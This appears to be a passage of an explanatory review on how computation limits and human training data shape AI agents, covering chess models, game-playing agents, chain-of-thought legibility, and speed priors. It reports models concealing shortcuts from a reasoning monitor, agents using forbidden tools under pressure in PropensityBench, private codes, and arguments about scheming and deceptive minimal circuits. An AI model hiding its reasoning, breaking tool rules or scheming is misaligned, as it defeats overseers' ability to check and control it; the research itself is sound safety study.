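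Otter still underpredicts blunders, which Kumar S attributes to their rarity in the training data. The method of choosing moves may also be part of the explanation. Kumar S looked at Otter's single most likely move, whereas Dziwniel and Lu drew moves at random according to the model's probabilities. If most players find the same sound move in a position, a model that always picks the most likely move will never blunder there, even if its probabilities exactly match how often people do. An agent trained on human data can therefore stop reproducing people's mistakes when a designer makes it favor its most likely moves more strongly.

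### An agent with both limits and human data

Lumine 2, an agent that appeared in December 2026, plays modern video games from start to finish using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that it completed the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours. An average player takes about 27.3 hours, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The agent also finished an expansion to the game that wasn't in its training data.

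Lumine 2 has several limits that resemble a person's. It sees the screen and acts five times a second. It has a detailed memory of the last 24 seconds and a sparser one that covers several minutes. These limits are there so that the agent can run in real time on the same graphics card as the game.

Lumine 2 also learned from over 10,000 hours of gameplay in 134 games. The players were presumably mostly people, since Zou knows of no earlier agent that had completed the main story of such a game. If Lumine 2 stops to search a room on the way to a mission marker, the reason may be that it can't plan 20 hours ahead, or that players in the recordings did the same. Its completion time doesn't help decide between these explanations, because two players with different habits can finish in the same number of hours.

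The agent's weaknesses are slightly more informative. Zou concludes that its recurring failures come mainly from problems with memory and with learning during a game, rather than with controlling the character. A person may also forget a clue from an hour ago, but usually remembers the current mission. A memory of a few minutes could therefore make the agent fail in ways that people don't, even if the recordings taught it to move and fight like a person.

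The previous version had the same ambiguity. According to *Lumine* (2025), it finished a five-hour storyline in the game *Genshin Impact* about as efficiently as people do. The source of the training data is clearer for the agent in *NitroGen* (2026), which Magne, Awadalla and colleagues trained to imitate players' actions in 40,000 hours of gameplay videos. With further training on a new game, it completed up to 52% more tasks than an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that human recordings make an agent more capable, but it doesn't show whether they make it more humanlike.

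### Separating the two causes

To separate the effects of limits and human data, researchers would need to train four agents for the same game, with the same network and the same amount of training. One would have both human data and a limit, one only the data, one only the limit, and one neither. Existing experiments each cover part of this design. The *Lunar Lander* study compared agents with and without limits, but none learned from human recordings. AlphaStar's developers varied both its action cap and its human data, but they reported how strong the agents were, not how closely they resembled people.

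*mini-psych-agent* (2026) varied how much memory language-model agents had in psychological tasks. The agents matched human choices better on average when they received the history of their interactions, and a compact version of that history gave much of the benefit. The best memory setup differed between tasks and models, and a closer match to people didn't always mean better performance. The experiment shows that removing memory can make an agent less humanlike even when it has learned from human text. It can't show what a limit on memory does without human data, because all the agents had learned from such text.

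Chess would suit the full experiment. Each limited agent could examine a fixed number of positions over a whole game and choose how to divide them among its moves, so that it could run short of positions as a person runs short of time. The limits would apply throughout training. The agents without a limit could examine any number of positions on every move. The two agents with human data would start by imitating people and be penalized for departing from the resulting policy, while the other two would learn only by self-play.

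Researchers could then test the agents on positions where people were short of time. If human limits are enough to produce human strategies, the limited self-play agent should blunder in many of the same positions as people. If the sceptics are right, it will blunder in different ones, even if its overall blunder rate is the same. If human data is the main reason agents play like people, both agents that learned from people should resemble them, whether or not they have the limit. As in the experiments on speed, the agents in each comparison would also need to be equally strong.

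The formula for a limited agent predicts that a tighter limit and a human default will reinforce each other. In the earlier example, where people play the familiar move 80% of the time, an agent with a uniform default and a loose limit (β = 3) plays it 5% of the time. Tightening the limit to β = 1 adds 22 percentage points, and switching to a human default adds 12. Doing both adds 55, much more than the sum of 34. Researchers would have to choose their measure in advance, though, because the two effects only add up, without reinforcing each other, when measured in log odds instead of percentages.

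The people in the recordings had limits, so an agent that imitates them picks up the effects of those limits even if it has none of its own. Using four agents doesn't remove this problem. Researchers could reduce it by training an agent only on moves that people made with plenty of time, then cutting its search and testing it on boards where people were in severe time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu's false-clock test suggests a starting point. When their model received the signs of a comfortable clock, it blundered on 9.0% of those time-trouble boards, compared with 11.6% for people. If cutting the new agent's search raised its blunder rate toward the human rate, and the extra blunders came on the boards where people blundered, the limit would be adding something that the training data didn't contain.

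## What limits on thinking do to language-model agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a designer lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. Many current agents reason in writing before they act, and people can read this chain of thought to see what the agent is considering.

A designer can limit how much computation the network does for each token or how many tokens the agent writes, and these limits should have opposite effects on how much of the agent's reasoning people can read. If the network can do only a little computation per token, the agent has to write down its intermediate results. An agent that can write only a few tokens has to skip steps, abbreviate them or do them inside the network.

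### Why long reasoning shows up in writing

Most language models are transformers, networks in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Suppose a question requires following a chain of 20 links, such as a teacher's teacher's teacher and so on, and one pass through the layers can follow at most five. The model then has to write at least three intermediate names before it can answer.

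Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this idea measurable. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation it can do between one readable point and the next. To estimate it, they break the network into simple operations, such as multiplying two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

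The simplest example is a neural network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies the function, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

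A cleverer arrangement might compute the same thing in fewer steps, so the exact depth of a function f is

depth(f) = the smallest longest path in any circuit that computes f

A circuit here is any arrangement of the simple operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits that are vastly larger than the network, because a giant lookup table could replace a long computation. Nobody can check all the remaining circuits, so the researchers calculate upper bounds. The table gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, for a text of T tokens.

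| Model | Most steps per token | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps in the largest model. Making the network bigger has a larger effect, since the largest model has 2.6 times the depth of the smallest. The largest model could carry out a chain of more than 11 million steps by writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but the chain would have to pass through a token at least once every 11,662 steps.

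A step here is something like a single multiplication, and useful reasoning probably takes a great many steps. The bounds also don't show how much of its depth a trained model uses. We can use them to compare designs, but not to work out how hard a task has to be before a model must write something down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do cite a result that suggests some tasks are hard enough. Under widely believed conjectures, very shallow circuits can't solve certain general planning problems.

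This is similar to the argument that a limited planner needs subgoals, because in both cases a limit on computation makes the agent break a long problem into pieces. But the limit doesn't explain why a person can read the pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute that mainly to training on human-written text. Later training rewards models for solving difficult problems, which gives the chain of thought a different purpose. They think this training has so far shaped the text less than human writing has, but that this could change if developers do much more of it. Here too, human data seems to account for much of the resemblance to people.

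The argument also depends on the type of network. A recurrent network passes information directly from one token to the next, so its hidden chain of computation can grow with the length of the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the growth rates, for L layers and D numbers per layer, as

transformer: L × (log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per layer and 131,072 tokens, the formulas give 1,740 and about 1.6 million. They leave out constant factors, so only the rough contrast is meaningful. Some proposed models would feed their internal state back in place of written tokens. If people can't read that state, the chain of hidden computation becomes much longer still.

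A model's opaque serial depth is the amount of step-by-step computation it can do without producing anything people can interpret, so estimates of it can depend on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which revises a draft over several steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret the intermediate steps, and only 1.1 times if they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can interpret these steps by asking questions about the model's reasoning and checking whether someone can answer them from the intermediate text alone.

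Even in an ordinary transformer, the limit forces the model to write out its reasoning only when the computation is long. A motive or a hint may influence the answer without needing many steps, and the model can then leave it out of the written reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models' written reasoning is not always faithful, meaning that it does not always reflect how they reached their answers.

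### What a token budget removes

A token budget caps how much a model may write before it answers. A length penalty subtracts reward during training for each token the model writes. Both can save money and time, but they work against the effect of limited depth.

Suppose a task needs a chain of a million steps and the model can do at most 10,000 of them per token. The model then needs at least 100 tokens. If it is allowed 1,000 tokens, it has room to explain its work. If it is allowed 100, it needs every token for the computation and has none left for explanation. If it is allowed 50, it can't complete the chain, so it has to guess or find a method with fewer steps.

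A length penalty can remove explanations well before the budget becomes that tight. If a right answer scores 1 point and each token subtracts 0.001, a 20-token sentence improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than two percentage points. A sentence like "The test looks wrong, so I'll write code that passes it anyway" might not raise that chance at all. It would be useful to a supervisor, but the penalty favors leaving it out, even if hiding it brings no reward.

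The penalty also encourages the model to pack more information into each token. In a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, one token can carry up to 18 bits. If ordinary prose carries four bits per token, 100 tokens of prose hold 400 bits, which a perfectly dense code could fit into 23 tokens, though only the model could read it. In the communication games, agents with no human text to learn from developed private codes, and penalizing message length made their messages shorter without making them readable.

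A language model starts from human text, so its writing has to change more before it becomes a private code. A designer could limit that change by also penalizing departures from ordinary writing, much as AlphaStar's training penalized departures from human play. But this would conflict with a penalty on length, because ordinary writing repeats itself and spells out connections, which is part of why people can follow it.

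Shorter reasoning may also be easier for people to check. Someone who reads 250 words a minute and has five minutes to check an agent's plan can read 1,250 words. If the agent writes 20,000, the reader will probably miss the important sentence even if it is there. A moderate limit on reasoning length could help by removing repetition and dead ends, as long as the reasons for the decision remain.

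The calculation of serial depth can't show which effect is larger, because it concerns what a network can do, not how readable its text will be. An experiment could give the same model several reasoning budgets and measure legibility and faithfulness at each. To measure legibility, people would read the reasoning and forecast the agent's next action. To measure faithfulness, researchers would add a hint that changes the answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. They would need to compare cases with equally good results, since a tight budget may reduce accuracy as well as length. They should also test caps on finished models separately from penalties in training, because only training penalties give a model the chance to develop a shorthand.

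### A penalty on what the reasoning reveals

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that offers a useful comparison, although it didn't limit how much the model could write. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

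In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same throughout training, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

The 61% figure could exaggerate how much the model concealed. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. That is a fall of only about 10%, so much of the drop in vocabulary may reflect briefer mentions. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would still have quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

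Google's penalty lowered reward more for admitting a shortcut than for writing something harmless of the same length, whereas a length penalty would treat the two alike. A length penalty would remove an admission only because the sentence didn't help the model earn reward. A supervisor might lose the warning under either penalty, but researchers could tell the two effects apart by checking whether mentions of shortcuts fall faster than the text as a whole.

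### Agents that hear they are running out of time

Limits may affect what an agent does as well as what it writes. An employee with an hour left might skip a safety check they would have done with a week left. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents behave similarly.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. Its instructions permit one tool and forbid the other, with a warning about the harm it would cause. Researchers ran each scenario under each of six kinds of pressure, for 5,874 tests per model.

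The agent first gets up to 12 turns without pressure. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, with up to 12 turns after each. In the time version, the deadline shrinks from over six months away to under an hour. In the resource version, the messages describe falling processing power and memory, until only one tool call remains. The senders become more senior, from automated notifications to top executives. The test ends if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

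The table shows how often seven of the 12 models used the forbidden tool. The second column of figures is the average across all six kinds of pressure, and the last is the same average after Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | All pressure | Time | Resources | Harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 40.3% |
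| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 18.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% | 70.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 64.2% |

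The rise in rule-breaking from 18.6% to 46.9% could be due to pressure, repeated tool failures, or both. The permitted tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the error isn't its own fault. By the last message, the agent has had both more pressure and more failures than at the start, and the totals don't separate their effects.

By the later rounds, the agent has also had more chances to use the forbidden tool. If it had a 4% chance of using the tool in each of the 13 rounds, whatever the messages said, it would have done so in 1 − 0.96¹³, or 41%, of scenarios by the end. Repeated chances alone would therefore produce a rise about as large as GPT-4o's, from 4.7% to 46.1%, although real scenarios differ in how strongly they encourage the tool's use.

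The timing of the forbidden calls is better evidence that the pressure messages matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of scenarios before any pressure, then in another 27% right after the first message. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, over 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. But any message that told the agent to keep going might have had this effect. Sehwag and colleagues could test this by sending some agents neutral reminders of the same length while the permitted tool keeps failing.

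Scarcity doesn't seem to have more effect than other kinds of pressure either. Across the 12 models, messages about time and resources had about the same effect as messages about money (49.0%), reduced oversight (48.2%) and threats to the agent's own survival (45.3%). Offers of more power had slightly less effect (42.8%). But time and resources were the two most effective kinds of pressure for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that broke the rules least, though for o3 they led the other kinds by only about one to four percentage points.

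The agents also didn't lose any time or computing power; they were only told that they had. Similarly, showing a chess model a false clock changed how often it blundered but not how much it computed. Language models were trained on a lot of text about people cutting corners before a deadline, so they may be reproducing that behavior rather than adapting to a limit. Sehwag and colleagues cite research suggesting that people generally avoid harmful acts unless they are under stress or have strong incentives. But they didn't test people in the same scenarios, so it's unclear how humanlike the agents' failures were.

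When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models answered in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. But giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised its use from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the instructions still named it and described the harm. A designer who tells an agent about a tight budget therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's knowledge of the rules. It would be safer to block the forbidden tool and give the agent an acceptable way to stop when the permitted tool fails.

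The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Greater capability alone may not have fixed the problem, since the correlation between a model's general ability and its use of the forbidden tool was only about 0.10.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that measure how efficiently an agent handles something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undoing a move and selecting a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, counts only inputs to the game as actions, so reasoning and using other tools don't add to the count.

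*VISTA* (2026), which describes an agent for such games, gives the official scoring formula. For each level that the agent completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the middle count among first-time players who completed the level. If people needed 50 actions, the scores are:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
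| 25 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.06 |

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic penalty on exploration. The first wasted actions lower the score most. Going from 50 to 51 actions lowers it by about four points out of 100, while going from 100 to 101 lowers it by half a point. Because of the 1.15 ceiling, an agent gains nothing by using fewer than about 93% of the human number of actions.

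Later levels carry more weight, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. The game score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, but extra credit on one level can make up for wasted actions on another.

This scoring discourages an agent from trying everything at random, which was one of its purposes. It doesn't measure whether an efficient agent explores the way people do. Suppose a person spends 30 actions finding out how a level works and 20 solving it, while an agent spends five finding out and 45 on a clumsy solution. Both use 50 actions and get the same score. *VISTA* also reports total actions, which distinguishes some runs with equal scores but wouldn't distinguish these two.

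Leaving reasoning out of the score may even make agents explore less like people. A person can press a key to see what happens more easily than they can work out every possibility in advance. An agent can write thousands of tokens before each key press without lowering its score, so it does best to think for a long time and try very little. As with the fuel penalties in *Lunar Lander*, what an agent uses sparingly depends on exactly what the designer counts.

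A limit on computation could change this balance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* distinguishes public tests, where leading models face no computing limit, from a hidden competition set, where systems run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours. When computation is scarce, an agent has more reason to try an action instead of thinking about it. To find out whether this makes exploration more humanlike, researchers could run the same agent in both settings and compare the order in which it tests things with the order seen in recordings of first-time players.

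### Would fast computation rule out scheming?

A more theoretical hope is that limiting computation could make a model honest. AI safety researchers say a model is scheming if it pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training only because this helps it later. Such a model has to do the extra work of figuring out what the training rewards, acting accordingly, and keeping track of when its own goal requires something else. A model that simply does the task can skip these steps, so a preference for fast computation, sometimes called a speed prior, should favor it.

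Suppose both models earn the same reward in training, but the honest one takes 1,000 operations per decision and the schemer 1,050. Any penalty per operation then favors the honest model. If the schemer earns 0.01 more per decision, the penalty has to exceed 0.01 / 50, or 0.0002 per operation, to still favor the honest model.

The comparison only shows that honesty takes less computation than scheming to produce the same behavior. Another strategy may take even less, such as relying on a misleading cue, as an agent in the toy example learned to do when its cap on bits ruled out the sound rule. A model that relies on a misleading cue fails to do what the designer wanted, even though it isn't scheming.

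It also matters whether the designer limits the total number of operations or the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Fifty extra operations always add fifty to the total, but if most of them can run in parallel with the rest, they add very little to the chain, so a network with limited serial depth could still have room for them.

*Open question*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, asks whether the smallest possible circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own goals and predicts well only while that serves them. The post leaves the question open and says it isn't clear that the danger is real.

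Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* replies that, under certain assumptions, even the smallest circuit can be deceptive. A system that must play any of millions of unfamiliar games would need an enormous circuit to store a strategy for each. A smaller circuit could instead contain a learning procedure that works out a strategy for each new game. If this procedure arrives at a deceptive strategy on some task, the circuit behaves deceptively even though it is as small as possible, because the pressure to be small applied to the learning procedure, not to the strategies it finds.

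The argument shows only that a small circuit isn't guaranteed to be honest, not how often one would be dishonest. It also assumes that learning or searching inside the circuit is the most efficient way to do some tasks. If modern networks can do those tasks more efficiently with stored rules, the argument is much weaker. A defender of speed priors could also try to penalize computation inside the learning procedure, but the designer would then have to influence a process that arose inside the network during training.

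Ordinary training doesn't push a model to compute less. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not it uses all of it well, and common penalties apply to the size of its weights rather than the number of operations. A length penalty does discourage extra thinking, but only when the model writes it down. If the extra steps of scheming fit inside a single forward pass, the penalty could remove them from the text while leaving them in the network.

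Hubinger proposes studying the question experimentally by varying current methods of regularization, the techniques that steer training toward some kinds of solution over others, and measuring how far the resulting models pursue the objective they were trained on. To test a speed prior, researchers would train otherwise similar models with different penalties on computation, then test them in conditions where behaving well no longer earns reward.
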